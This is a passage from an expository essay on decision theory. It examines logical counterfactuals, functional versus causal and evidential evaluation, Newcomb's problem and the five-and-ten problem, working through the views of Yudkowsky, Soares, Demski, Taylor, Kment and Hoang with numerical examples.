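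Suppose a woman stays at home on election day and her candidate loses by 500 votes. On a causal evaluation, voting would have taken her an hour and changed nothing. On a logical evaluation, if she had voted, other people whose decisions come from the same algorithm would have voted too. If she stayed at home because one vote rarely decides an election, perhaps 1,000 other supporters reasoned the same way, and her candidate would have won. If she stayed at home because she never goes out in the rain, perhaps only 300 others follow the same rule, and her candidate would still have lost.

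The analyst also has to consider who was predicting these voters' turnout. Suppose the rival party forecasts it by modelling how people like her think, and would have responded to a higher forecast by bringing out 600 more of its own supporters. Even with the 1,000 extra votes, her candidate would then have lost by about 100.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it, and they count ordinary causal dependence as a special case. Barnett finds no strict definition in their paper and suggests one with three parts. An event depends on the output of the agent's function if it is the agent's act, if it is a logical consequence of the output, or if something else that depends on the output causes it. (Barnett states the last part simply as causal dependence between physical events.)

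The woman's own vote and the rival party's extra canvassing fit this definition easily. The forecast is harder to fit, because a fallible forecast doesn't strictly follow from anything about her algorithm. Another difficulty arises for options the agent was certain not to take. If the analyst supposes a logical falsehood, such as a function returning what it doesn't return, every statement follows from it in classical logic.

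### Does a physical system settle which algorithm it runs?

Critics of functional decision theory, including the philosophers William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz, object that the physical facts about a system do not determine which algorithm it runs. For example, a circuit might output a high voltage only if both its inputs are high. This circuit computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if a low voltage does, and the wiring does not determine which voltage stands for "true".

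This can leave a logical evaluation without a definite result. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma consult identical machines, and both machines light a lamp. One player takes a lit lamp as an instruction to defect, and the other takes it as an instruction to cooperate. The defector gets 3, but it is unclear what the defector would have got by cooperating.

If the algorithm's output is "on" or "off", both players use the same algorithm. Changing its output turns both lamps off, so the defector cooperates, the cooperator defects, and the expected utility of cooperating is 0. If the output is "cooperate" or "defect", the players use different algorithms. Changing one may leave the other unchanged, and the expected utility of cooperating is then 2. Defecting is best under either description, but until the analyst chooses one, cooperating has no single expected utility and the evaluation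 is not well defined.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they are agnostic about what computations are. They refer to a shared function only to simplify the exposition, and could instead say that the decision-makers depend on each other. An analyst who takes this approach doesn't have to decide what the machines really compute. She can call the outputs "cooperate" and "defect", note that the players always make opposite moves because their machines work alike, and get 0 again. The names then cause no error, but she still has to know that if one lamp had gone out, the other would have too.

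People often do know what a system is computing. Two calculators can differ in design and still give the same answer to the same sum, and hardly anyone doubts that both are adding. The buttons and display have an established use, which rules out the strange interpretations. An agent's acts also have an established meaning in a decision problem, because the payoffs depend on them. This reply is good for a calculator or a chess program but weaker for a person, because knowing what her acts are does not tell us which of many possible procedures led to them.

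An analyst who isn't sure which algorithm an agent runs can assign a probability to each candidate. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in their version of the smoking problem. The gene (a lesion, in their telling) decides which of two utility functions the agent has, so the agent can't tell which of two decision functions she is running. She calculates that smoking is worth an extra $1,000 multiplied by the probability that the function she is varying controls her act.

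Similarly, let w be the analyst's probability that the other player in the prisoner's dilemma runs the agent's algorithm, and suppose that he defects if he runs a different one. When the algorithm returns "cooperate", the agent's expected payoff is 2 × w + 0 × (1 − w) = 2w. When it returns "defect", she gets 1. So cooperation is better if w exceeds one half.

This deals with ignorance about whether two people run the same algorithm, but critics argue that there may be no fact to know. If there isn't, no investigation can show that w should have been 0.4 rather than 0.6. The objection is weakest when the sameness is easy to establish, as with two copies of one file or a predictor that runs the agent's own code, and strongest against a claim that 1,000 voters all share one woman's algorithm.

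### Two programs that always agree

Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma. One calculates the causal expected utility of each move and picks the move with the higher utility. The other looks up the game in a stored list and plays the move given there. The two programs give the same answer for every game either will ever face, and both defect in this one.

If an algorithm is just a pairing of inputs with outputs, the two programs run the same one. Supposing that it returns "cooperate" changes both moves, and cooperation is better by 2 to 1. But if an algorithm is a series of steps, the programs run different ones, so supposing that the calculating program cooperates doesn't change the list's move, and defection is better by 1 to 0. Yudkowsky and Soares don't choose between these meanings. They call the agent's decision procedure a mathematical function, but also "a collection of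 rules and methods" for selecting an action.

Two examples help a little. In the first, calculators of different design show that the steps needn't match. In the second, a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so agreement alone isn't enough.

It seems sensible, then, to ask how "defect" came to be on the list. Suppose a programmer filled in the list by running the calculating program and copying its answers. If the calculation had come out differently, the list would have been different too, so the analyst should change both moves. The same holds if he did the calculation by hand, because he then ran the algorithm himself. But if he wrote "defect" because he distrusts people, the agreement is like the colour of the calculators, and the analyst should change only one move. She can't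 tell these cases apart by testing the programs or reading their code, so she has to find out how the programmer chose what to write.

### Habits and painted stones

A habit is at most a simple algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low" and ask what it would mean for this program to choose "High". They also ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. We can easily imagine a different word on the rock, but that would be a different inscription, not a case in which the inscription "Low" gave a different answer.

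For the thousand habitual agents in Newcomb's problem, this hardly matters. If an agent's habit had been different, the predictor would have read the different habit. Allowing for the 1% of slips, the figures for each habit are:

- habit of taking one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,010
- habit of taking both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990

The analyst can call this a logical evaluation, but an ordinary causal evaluation of the habit, in place of the act, gives the same figures. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, in Newcomb's problem it makes no difference whether one changes the agent's decision rule physically or logically. (The ten agents who slipped are a separate matter. A slip isn't an output of the habit, so these figures don't say whether slipping was a good thing to do.)

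The verdict is different under the substitution reading. If a functional decision theorist replaces one of the thousand agents after the predictor has filled the boxes, she gets $1,000 more by taking both, whichever habit the original agent had. If she replaces the agent before then, the problem has no answer as stated, because it doesn't specify what the predictor does with someone who has no habit.

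Two habitual defectors in a prisoner's dilemma are harder to judge. Suppose they are strangers, and one learned to distrust people at work and the other at cards. Both follow the rule "defect", so they clearly compute the same function. Yet it would be odd to think that if one had been more trusting, the other would have been too. Their agreement is a coincidence, so the analyst should value cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1. If they are instead sisters who learned the habit from their mother, a change in what she taught them would have changed both, and cooperating would be worth 2 and defecting 1. But the analyst can represent the mother's influence on both moves with an ordinary causal graph.

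A logical evaluation differs from a causal one mainly when several agents or predictors work out the same problem. It adds little to a causal evaluation of agents that don't work anything out.

### Drawing the logical connections

The natural way to make all this precise is to add functions to a causal graph. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, examine this proposal. (A counterpossible is a supposition that is logically impossible.) For the twins, the graph has a node for their shared algorithm, with an arrow to each player's move, and an arrow from each move to the utility of the player under evaluation. To evaluate cooperation, the analyst:

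1. sets the algorithm's node to "cooperate";
2. follows the arrows and changes both moves to match;
3. records the resulting utility, which is 2.

She does the same for defection and gets 1. A purely causal graph, by contrast, has no arrow between the two moves and no shared algorithm that both depend on. If the other player cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1.

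The method works once the analyst has the right graph, but Soares and Fallenstein have no general way to construct one. The analyst has to find a single node for the agent's algorithm, which raises the same difficulty as finding a single node for its action. She then has to recognise the same algorithm elsewhere, where it may be written in another programming language or deliberately made hard to read.

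Finding every exact copy would still not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the analyst draws an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's move, and another from the source of randomness, she gets:

- cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Suppose she looks only for exact copies and doesn't draw the arrow from the algorithm. The agent in fact defects, so she observes that the opponent cooperates 20% of the time, and she treats that as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 0.4 and defecting 1.4. One missing arrow has reversed the verdict. (With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the opponent's move matches the agent's more than 75% of the time.)

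It is also unclear how a change to one function should affect others. The case is fairly easy when the opponent's instructions mention the agent's algorithm. But suppose the opponent is an economist who has never heard of this agent and predicts its move from a rough model of how causal decision theorists behave. If the agent's algorithm had returned "cooperate", would the rough model have predicted cooperation? Soares and Fallenstein say we need a better notion of how changing one logical fact can affect another to answer such questions. They also try searching for formal proofs instead of drawing a graph, but this can go wrong when the agent provably won't take some option.

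Although Arbital favours logical decision theories, it also reports that nobody has a general method for building causal models that include logical facts. It says the probability rules for such models probably can't represent anything much more complicated than one algorithm running in two places. The economist's model is more complicated than that, and so are most of the ways people predict each other.

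Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph in their formula as given, just as causal decision theorists take a causal graph as given. But causal decision theorists can appeal to Pearl's account of how to discover causes from observation and experiment, while Yudkowsky and Soares know of no such account for logical connections. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They take some comfort in people's being fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and at thinking through what follows. An analyst who relies on the same intuition can reach sensible verdicts in simple cases but has no method for settling a disagreement with an analyst whose intuition differs.

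### Looking for an experiment

MacDermott and colleagues suppose that the twins start from the same source code, which a compiler turns into a decision rule for each of them. An experimenter could change one twin's compiled rule and leave the other's alone. MacDermott and colleagues call this the physical notion of an intervention. On the logical notion, we imagine that the source code compiles differently everywhere, which changes both twins.

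If an experimenter tried to imitate the logical intervention by editing the source file before either player compiled it, both players would cooperate and each would get 2. But she would have tested a different program, one that returns "cooperate", and the result would be an ordinary causal effect of editing a file that both players use.

Her method also can't be applied to every agent that might matter. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens, whose mathematicians discovered arithmetic independently. On their theory, both calculators' outputs depend on the same function, but there is no file an experimenter could edit to change both. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to learn the effects of a logical intervention from observation or experiment.

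MacDermott and colleagues think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, because the two seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers doubt are well defined. The updateless theory ranks decision rules by the utility one would expect on learning that an agent has the rule, ignoring what the agent has observed. For a decision rule d, this is E[U | rule = d]. As with other evidential evaluations, an analyst can estimate it from records.

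The substitute works well for the twins, provided the analyst studies only pairs of identical players. Each player averages 2 in pairs whose rule is to cooperate and 1 in pairs whose rule is to defect. The cooperating pairs run other algorithms, so she doesn't have to imagine causal decision theory returning "cooperate".

This way of comparing decision rules also works for the share-trading programs and the researcher who knew about the scandal. The analyst who studied every program, whether or not it had received the message, was already using it, and she found that the programs disposed to refuse did far better.

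The substitute fails in the smoking gene case. If people with the gene tend to have the rule "smoke", then having that rule is bad news. The substitute therefore favours abstaining, while a logical evaluation still favours smoking. Barnett rejects evidential evaluation of rules for this reason.

MacDermott and colleagues treat the smoking problem as one of the doubtful ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it "badly confused". They object that the agent must be ignorant of her own desires and believe in a correlation that would not exist if everyone reasoned as she does. But neither condition is strange for an onlooker, who is often ignorant of other people's desires. If most of those people smoke or abstain from habit, the correlation between their habits and their genes can be real. For judging agents like these, updateless evidential theory is a poor substitute unless the analyst also knows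 which correlations to ignore.

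## Can the analyst evaluate an option the agent was certain not to take?

A program is allowed to take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its code is a single instruction to take the $5. An analyst who has read the code wants to report that the program should have taken the $10, and hardly anyone would disagree. But she is certain that the program does not take the $10, and that certainty is a problem for all three constructions.

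To evaluate the option evidentially, she needs E[U | takes $10]. Conditional probability is usually defined as the ratio P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that if she is certain A is false, both parts of the ratio are zero, and 0/0 has no value. She has the same problem with the undamaged delivery vans that never took the fast route.

A causal evaluation seems to work better. The analyst cuts the arrow from the code to the act, sets the act to "$10", and calculates a payoff of $10. But if the world is deterministic, the laws of nature and yesterday's state already guaranteed that the program would take the $5. Her scenario therefore requires either a violation of those laws or a different past. This rarely matters, because the value of a banknote doesn't depend on either.

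To evaluate the option logically, the analyst supposes that this exact code returns "$10", which is a contradiction. In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So she can prove that if the program takes the $10 it gains $10, and also that if it takes the $10 it loses $1,000.

### Bets on the past and on the laws

Ahmed devised cases in which it does matter whether a causal evaluation changes the laws or the past. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a version in which the agent is certain that determinism is true. She can raise her arm or leave it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guaranteed that she would leave it down. The payoffs are:

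| Act | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave it down | $1 | −$10 |

If she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1. If she leaves it down, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she should leave it down, and Kment agrees.

Causal decision theorists often follow David Lewis in holding the past fixed and allowing a tiny violation of the laws (a "small miracle") at or just before the act. Since P concerns only the past and the actual laws, her act makes no difference to whether P is true. If p is the probability of P, raising the arm is worth 11p − 1 dollars and leaving it down is worth 11p − 10, so raising it is better by $9.

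The result is even stranger when the analyst knows that the agent never raises her arm. The analyst then sets p at 1, values raising the arm at $10 and leaving it down at $1, and reports that the agent gave up $9. But under determinism nobody can collect that $10, because P is false of anyone who raises their arm.

Some philosophers hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. Their approach gets this bet right, but Kment shows that it fails when the bet is changed slightly. In the changed bet, P is the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, lead from yesterday's actual state to a lowered arm. An analyst who holds the laws fixed must then hold P fixed too, so raising the arm again comes out $9 ahead. In 2023 Gallow proposed a theory that is meant to hold both the laws and the starting conditions fixed. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* is a sceptical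 account of it.

In another of Ahmed's cases, an agent can assert or deny a statement L, which would be a deterministic law of nature if true. The agent scores 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. Suppose an analyst is certain that L is true and that a particular program always denies it. The denial scores 0. But if she keeps the past fixed and imagines the program asserting L, she has to imagine an exception to L, which would make the assertion false, so it would also score 0. By this standard, she can't fault the program for denying a law she knows to be true.

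### Kment's rule

Kment thinks the causal evaluation goes wrong because it gives up facts that the agent had no influence over. He proposes holding all such facts fixed, including the laws and the past, and evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. If raising the arm is compatible with the past and the laws, P is false and the act is worth −$1. Leaving it down is worth $1.

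The rule gives the same values as an evidential evaluation for someone who is certain that facts beyond the agent's influence determine the act, and the same values as a causal evaluation for someone who is certain that they don't. For someone who is uncertain, it gives a weighted average of the two.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 95% of the time. Let w be the probability that the act was predetermined, given that it is compatible with the facts beyond the agent's influence, and suppose w is the same for both acts. One-boxing is better by $899,000 on the evidential evaluation, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 on the causal one. One-boxing is therefore better overall if w × 899,000 exceeds (1 − w) × 1,000, that is, if w is above 1/900, so even a slight suspicion of determinism is enough to favor it. Kment accepts that one-boxing is sometimes right and restricts the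 dominance argument for two-boxing accordingly. Many two-boxers will disagree, since the agent can't affect the contents of the box whether or not the laws are deterministic.

The rule can also favour a statement that is probably false. In an example of Kment's, a random device has picked one of three descriptions of the world to be true:

- with probability 60%, L is true and the agent is bound to deny it;
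- with probability 10%, L is true and the agent is bound to assert it;
- with probability 30%, L is false and the laws leave the agent's act open.

L has a probability of 70%. To evaluate asserting L, the analyst drops the 60% case, which rules out asserting it, and L is then true with probability 10/40, or one quarter. To evaluate denying L, the analyst drops the 10% case, which rules out denying it, and L is then false with probability 30/90, or one third. So the agent should deny L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, though an analyst who only asked whether L was more likely to be true than false would advise asserting it.

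The rule doesn't help the analyst in the case of the two notes. The program's code is among the facts that its act can't influence, and she knows what the code is. She gives zero probability to the assumption that taking the $10 is compatible with those facts, so she is dividing by zero again. Kment's rule suits someone who believes that an act is predetermined but doesn't know which act it is.

### How an agent can prove that it should take $5

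The difficulty with proofs first came up for programs that reason about themselves. In what Demski and Garrabrant call the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows its own code and the rules of its world must take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

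Surprisingly, if the agent searches for long enough it will take the $5. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent will find the proof and take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
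3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's own logic is strong enough to prove this.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a logic that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof "spurious". More thinking won't correct the mistake, because taking the $5 makes S true.

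This circularity doesn't apply to an outside analyst, because her proofs don't affect which note the program takes. But if she can prove the program won't perform an act, conditionals about that act are still useless to her.

Soares and Fallenstein examine a procedure that relies on these conditionals to evaluate acts. It starts with the best possible outcome and works down. For each outcome, it goes through the acts in order, looking for a proof that the act leads to that outcome, and names the first act for which it finds one. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical players who both run the procedure, it finds no proof that either move yields a payoff of 3. It does find a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it names cooperation.

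The procedure fails on the program that always returns "Low". High leads to an outcome worth 3, Med to one worth 2, and Low to one worth 1. If the procedure considers Med before High, it proves that the program doesn't return "Med". From this it proves that if the program did return "Med", the outcome would be worth 3, so it names Med as the best option.

Similarly, it assigns the best outcome on the list to every act that a fixed program provably never takes. It would correctly rank the $10 note above the $5 note, but it could give the same ranking if the $10 note were a worthless forgery, provided it considered that note first.

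The procedure is safe when it evaluates itself. If it could prove that it won't return a certain act, it could also prove that this act leads to the best outcome. It would then have to return either that act or another that provably leads to the best outcome. If its logic is consistent, it can't return the act it ruled out, so it returns the other one and gets the best outcome. If it can't rule out any of its acts, all the conditionals it proves are genuine. The analyst doesn't have this protection because she doesn't control what the program returns.

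### What an outsider can borrow from these agents

The simplest remedy for spurious proofs is to look for short proofs first. In the five-and-ten problem, there are very short proofs that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10, so the agent takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant warn that spurious proofs can be short too. If the world is harder to predict, the agent needs a longer proof of the actual payoffs, but a spurious proof is hardly any longer than before.

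An analyst can limit her search in this way without the agent's help. The limit works best when the agent is complicated. It may take a few lines to prove that a certain chess move loses the queen, but billions of steps to work out from a chess program's code which move it will make. If she stops long before that, she can't prove that the program avoids the losing move, so she can't use that fact to prove absurd things about the move. The limit is useless for the program with one instruction, because she can prove in one line that it takes the $5.

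Another remedy is a rule that makes the agent do something else if it is too sure of what it will do. This only works if the agent follows the rule, and the program being evaluated has no such rule. Even if it did, the rule would only keep the agent from foreseeing its own act, and an analyst with a faster computer might still foresee it.

The agent could also explore by taking each option now and then at random, in a way it can't predict. Each option then has some chance of being taken, and if the agent faces similar problems often enough, it can learn what each one leads to. The device that switched the delivery van's route worked this way. But an analyst judging a choice that a program has already made can't go back and make the program explore.

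Exploration can also mislead the analyst. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a security guard job with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only when a certain random number comes up, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing. An analyst who had records only of random thefts might conclude that stealing is profitable, even though an agent that stole routinely would never get the job.

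Adding a little doubt doesn't help much either. An agent that is only 95% sure it is in the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong when it reasons about the case where it is. If an analyst allows for hardware failure, the value she calculates for taking the $10 may be the value of a malfunction, as with the van.

Demski and Garrabrant observe that correct counterfactuals are easy to write down from outside, because whoever sets a problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where different agents can go. For the two notes, everything else is a rule that pays out whatever the agent takes. The analyst can put "$10" into the rule and read off $10 without assuming anything about the agent's code. This is the best way to evaluate the program that takes the $5, and it justifies the causal construction's answer. But Demski and Garrabrant add that making the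 hole is "most of the work". When other parts of the world contain copies or predictions of the agent, the analyst must also decide which of those to replace.

### What a judge with more computing power loses

The researcher Jessica Taylor argues that we should give up logical counterfactuals. She imagines a robot that learns its own source code and then does X. Later it runs the code and sees that the code was always going to return X. The robot would like to keep believing that it could have done Y, but a world in which that code returns Y is contradictory, and anyone who reasons about it for long will reach the contradiction.

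Taylor describes two ways to do without such worlds. In one, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can usefully ask what follows if it does X and what follows if it does Y. Once somebody has enough computing power to work out that it does X, every statement that begins "if the robot does Y" is trivially true, so the two options can no longer be compared.

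Taylor points out that this makes it hard for one agent to evaluate another's act, because the two know different things. Suppose two analysts are judging a chess program that has thirty legal moves. One can't work out from the code which move the program will make, so she compares all thirty in the ordinary way. The other has run the code on a large computer and knows the move, so her conditionals about the remaining twenty-nine are empty.

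The second analyst's extra knowledge is no reason to prefer her judgment, because it has no bearing on how good any move is and it takes away her means of comparing them. It was reasonable to defer to the friend who had seen into the opaque box, because she knew how much each option would pay. The second analyst can judge the program only if she sets aside what she learned by running it, and she has to specify how much else to set aside. If she and the first analyst set aside different things, a nonrealist can't say that either has the facts wrong.

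### Imagining different code

Taylor's other alternative is policy-dependent source code, where a policy is a decision rule. If the robot had done Y, its decision rule would have been different, so its code would have been different, and it would have seen different code when it looked. This involves no contradiction. In the case of the two notes, the analyst imagines that somebody wrote a program that takes the $10, and she values the act at $10. The past would have to differ too, since the programmers would have written something else. Taylor says that tracing the change back will lead to some difference in the laws, the starting conditions or a random event.

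Taylor preferred this view when she proposed it because it gives all judges the same kind of counterfactual to reason about. Abram Demski, discussing it with her, suspected that it only moves the contradictions further back, for example to a conflict between the new code and how the programmers came to write it.

He also worried that the most plausible world in which an agent acts differently may be very unlike ours. Suppose a program has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, we have to imagine a program that had the same experience and went right anyway. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in worlds where going right is about to yield 100. Going right would then look better for reasons unrelated to the real program's situation. Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are odder still, because we have to suppose that a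 perfect maximiser's code produces going right. It is easier to believe that an agent that goes right has some other goal, or doesn't maximise anything.

Demski's worry can arise even for the two notes. Suppose the programmer saw that the $10 note was forged, and so told the program to take the $5. He would have written "$10" only if the note had been genuine. If an analyst imagines different code and infers that the note was genuine, she will value it at $10 and call the program's choice a mistake. If she changes the code but keeps the note forged, taking it is worth nothing and the program chose well.

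The second answer is clearly right. But to get it, the analyst has to change the code and hold everything earlier fixed, which is an ordinary causal intervention on the code. She also has to choose the new code, since many programs take the $10. Taylor concedes that her proposal doesn't determine which one to use. A natural choice is the old code with a single exception for this case. Taylor has since said that policy-dependent source code works less well than she first thought.

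### Conditional probability without division

Drawing on the philosopher Alan Hájek, Demski favours a different repair, which is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. P(B | A) can then have a value even if P(A) is zero. Suppose someone picks a point on the Earth's surface at random. The probability that it lies exactly on the equator is zero, but if it does, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely one half.

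On this approach, the analyst can be certain that the program takes the $5 and still have a definite value for E[U | takes $10]. Demski claims that an agent that chooses by such probabilities can avoid the five-and-ten problem. The analyst should suppose that the program takes the $10, which leaves open that she misread the code or that the machine made an error. She should not suppose that this code returns "$10", because that is a contradiction, and on the usual axioms every statement has probability 1 given a contradiction.

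It is harder to justify a particular value for the conditional probability. For the point on the equator, the symmetry of the globe suggests one half. For the program, the analyst can consistently assume that if it takes the $10 note, it gains $10 with probability 1, or that it loses $1,000 with probability 1. The code and the records of what the program did don't settle which to choose. She chooses the $10 because she knows how the notes pay out. Basic conditional probabilities let her express that knowledge, but she must already have it.

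### Observers who predict an agent better than it predicts itself

An analyst who is only almost certain what an agent will do can still condition on the other options without dividing by zero. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) splits a decision-maker into Emma, who forms beliefs by the laws of probability, and Dan, who makes the decisions. He assumes that Emma is never certain what Dan will do, so she gives each of his options some positive probability. Hoang calls a decision "counterfactually" good if Emma's expected reward conditional on it is at least as high as on any alternative. Despite the name, this is an evidential evaluation, and Emma is in much the same position as an outside analyst judging Dan.

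Hoang proves that for any number n of options, there is a problem in which Emma must assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to Dan deciding badly. Dan has to choose one of n opaque boxes. A predictor knows everything Emma's beliefs are based on, so it can work out how likely she thinks Dan is to take each box. It puts a reward in the lowest-numbered box to which she assigns a probability of 1/n or less, and leaves the others empty. Such a box must exist, because n probabilities all above 1/n would add up to more than 1.

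Suppose there are four boxes, and Emma's probabilities that Dan will take each one are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The reward goes into the third box, the first with a probability of at most 25%. Emma knows the predictor's rule and her own probabilities, so she knows where the reward is. She thinks there is an 80% chance that Dan will take one of the other boxes. If her probability that he would take the third box rose above 25%, the predictor would put the reward in a different box.

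Hoang's theorem is narrower than the heading he gives this part of his paper, "Counterfactual optimization is impossible". It shows that in one kind of problem Emma can't expect Dan to decide well. It doesn't show that he will decide badly, and he may well take the third box. The theorem also applies only when the rewards depend on Emma's uncertainty about Dan. Hoang's example of a case it doesn't cover is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, whose environment can't respond to how sure the agent is of its next act. Nor does the theorem apply to an analyst whose beliefs the predictor ignores. She can be 99% sure both that Dan will take the third box and that he will choose well.

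A second theorem of Hoang's covers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor starts from the same assumptions as Emma and has all her data, and perhaps more. It works out a probability that Dan will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Let p be Emma's own probability that Dan takes one box, and let σ² be the variance of the predictor's probability, as she estimates it. Hoang shows that, for Emma, the probability that the opaque box is full is:

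- p + σ²/p if Dan takes one box;
- p − σ²/(1 − p) if he takes both.

The difference between these is σ² / [p(1 − p)]. One-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing if the difference is at least the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts.

If the predictor knows nothing about Dan that Emma doesn't know, σ² is zero and two-boxing is better, as it was for an analyst who knew the agent's habit. But a small advantage for the predictor is enough to reverse this. Suppose Emma thinks Dan is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor's probability for one-boxing is equally likely to be 48.4% or 51.6%. The difference is then about 0.00102, and the expected payoff from one-boxing is about $24 higher.

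If Emma believes that the predictor is never wrong, σ² equals p(1 − p), and the difference is 1 no matter how sure she is of what Dan will do. Whether p is 0.5 or 0.999999, she values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. If she is completely certain that Dan takes one box, σ² and p(1 − p) are both zero, and the value of two-boxing is undefined.

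## Should the judgement fall on the act, the decision rule or the whole agent?

An analyst who can't value an act that an agent was certain not to take may still be able to judge the agent's decision rule. Among the thousand agents, a habitual two-boxer takes one box only by accident, but 500 others take one box by habit. The analyst can therefore compare the two habits without supposing anything impossible. As before, the one-boxing habit is worth $1,000,010 on average and the two-boxing habit $990.

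Causal decision theory gives the same figures as evidential decision theory if the analyst sets each habit before the predictor reads it. The two theories disagree about the act but agree about the habit:

| What the analyst evaluates | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The act, evidentially | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The act, causally | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The habit, by either theory | $1,000,010 | $990 |

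So by causal decision theory, one-boxing was the wrong act for each of the 495 habitual one-boxers and cost them $1,000, but the habit that led them to do it was better than the two-boxing habit by $999,020. These verdicts are consistent because the predictor filled the boxes after the habits formed and before anyone acted. If the analyst could change habits only after the boxes were filled, with half of them full and half empty, the one-boxing habit would be worth $500,010 and the two-boxing habit $500,990, so one-boxing would be the wrong habit as well as the wrong act.

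In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes a "global" theory on which the right act is the one that maximises expected utility, and the same test applies to rules, people and anything else one might evaluate. On the causal version, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person she is. These verdicts are consistent because one concerns the act and the other the person.

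An indirect theory instead calls an act right if it conforms to the best rule, whatever the act achieves. By that standard the 495 acted correctly, but so did the five habitual two-boxers who took one box by mistake and left with nothing. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue for a theory of this kind, and finds it odd that they present it as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, which judge acts directly. An outside analyst learns more by judging the habit and the act separately, because this shows how much of an agent's winnings came from each.

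Similarly, some consequentialists in ethics answer the question "What if everybody did that?" by judging rules instead of acts. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* defends continuing to judge acts but adjusting the decision theory. An analyst who wants to approve of one-boxing could do the same, since an evidential evaluation of the act already favours it.

### Where to make the change

To ask what an agent could have done, the analyst has to imagine changing something. *Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"* (Salamon, 2009) describes three options. The analyst can change the act while leaving its causes as they were, change the physical circuitry between the agent's senses and its acts, or change the output of the agent's algorithm, treated as a mathematical object that several machines may share.

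In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes comes out ahead if we imagine changing only the agent's act. Taking one box comes out ahead if we imagine changing the agent's algorithm, and also if we imagine changing its inner workings, provided the predictor scanned them. The last two tests disagree when the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who runs the same algorithm but has never scanned the agent. Changing the agent's inner workings has no physical effect on the other player, so defecting comes out ahead. Cooperating comes out ahead if we imagine changing the algorithm's output, because that changes both players' moves.

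Changing an agent's inner workings affects the prediction only if the predictor's information comes from those workings, and it may come from elsewhere. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. If we change a Scottish woman's inner workings so that she takes both boxes, she is still Scottish, so the predictor still fills the opaque box. The two-boxing rule therefore earns her $1,000 more than the one-boxing rule, just as the act of taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one.

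A reader of Salamon's post suggested a predictor who looks only for a coloured dot on the agent's forehead. A red dot marks people with a brain disorder that makes them answer "one box" to every question. Giving someone the disorder before the predictor looks would fill the box if the disorder causes the dot, but not if some third thing causes both. An analyst who calls one-boxing the better rule therefore has to know what the predictor looks at and what causes it.

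### Six evaluations of the same agent

MacDermott and colleagues arrange the possibilities in a table of six by combining two choices. One is whether the analyst conditions, intervenes physically or intervenes logically (so that a change in one place changes whatever computes the same thing). The other is whether she evaluates the act in light of what the agent observed, which they call "updateful", or evaluates the whole decision rule and ignores what the agent observed, which they call "updateless". If a is the act, o the observation and d the decision rule, the formulas are:

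- evidential: E[U | a, o] when updateful, E[U | d] when updateless;
- causal and logical: E[U | do(a), o] when updateful, E[U | do(d)] when updateless.

The causal and logical formulas look alike, but the analyst applies them to different graphs. The arrows in the logical graph also represent logical dependence.

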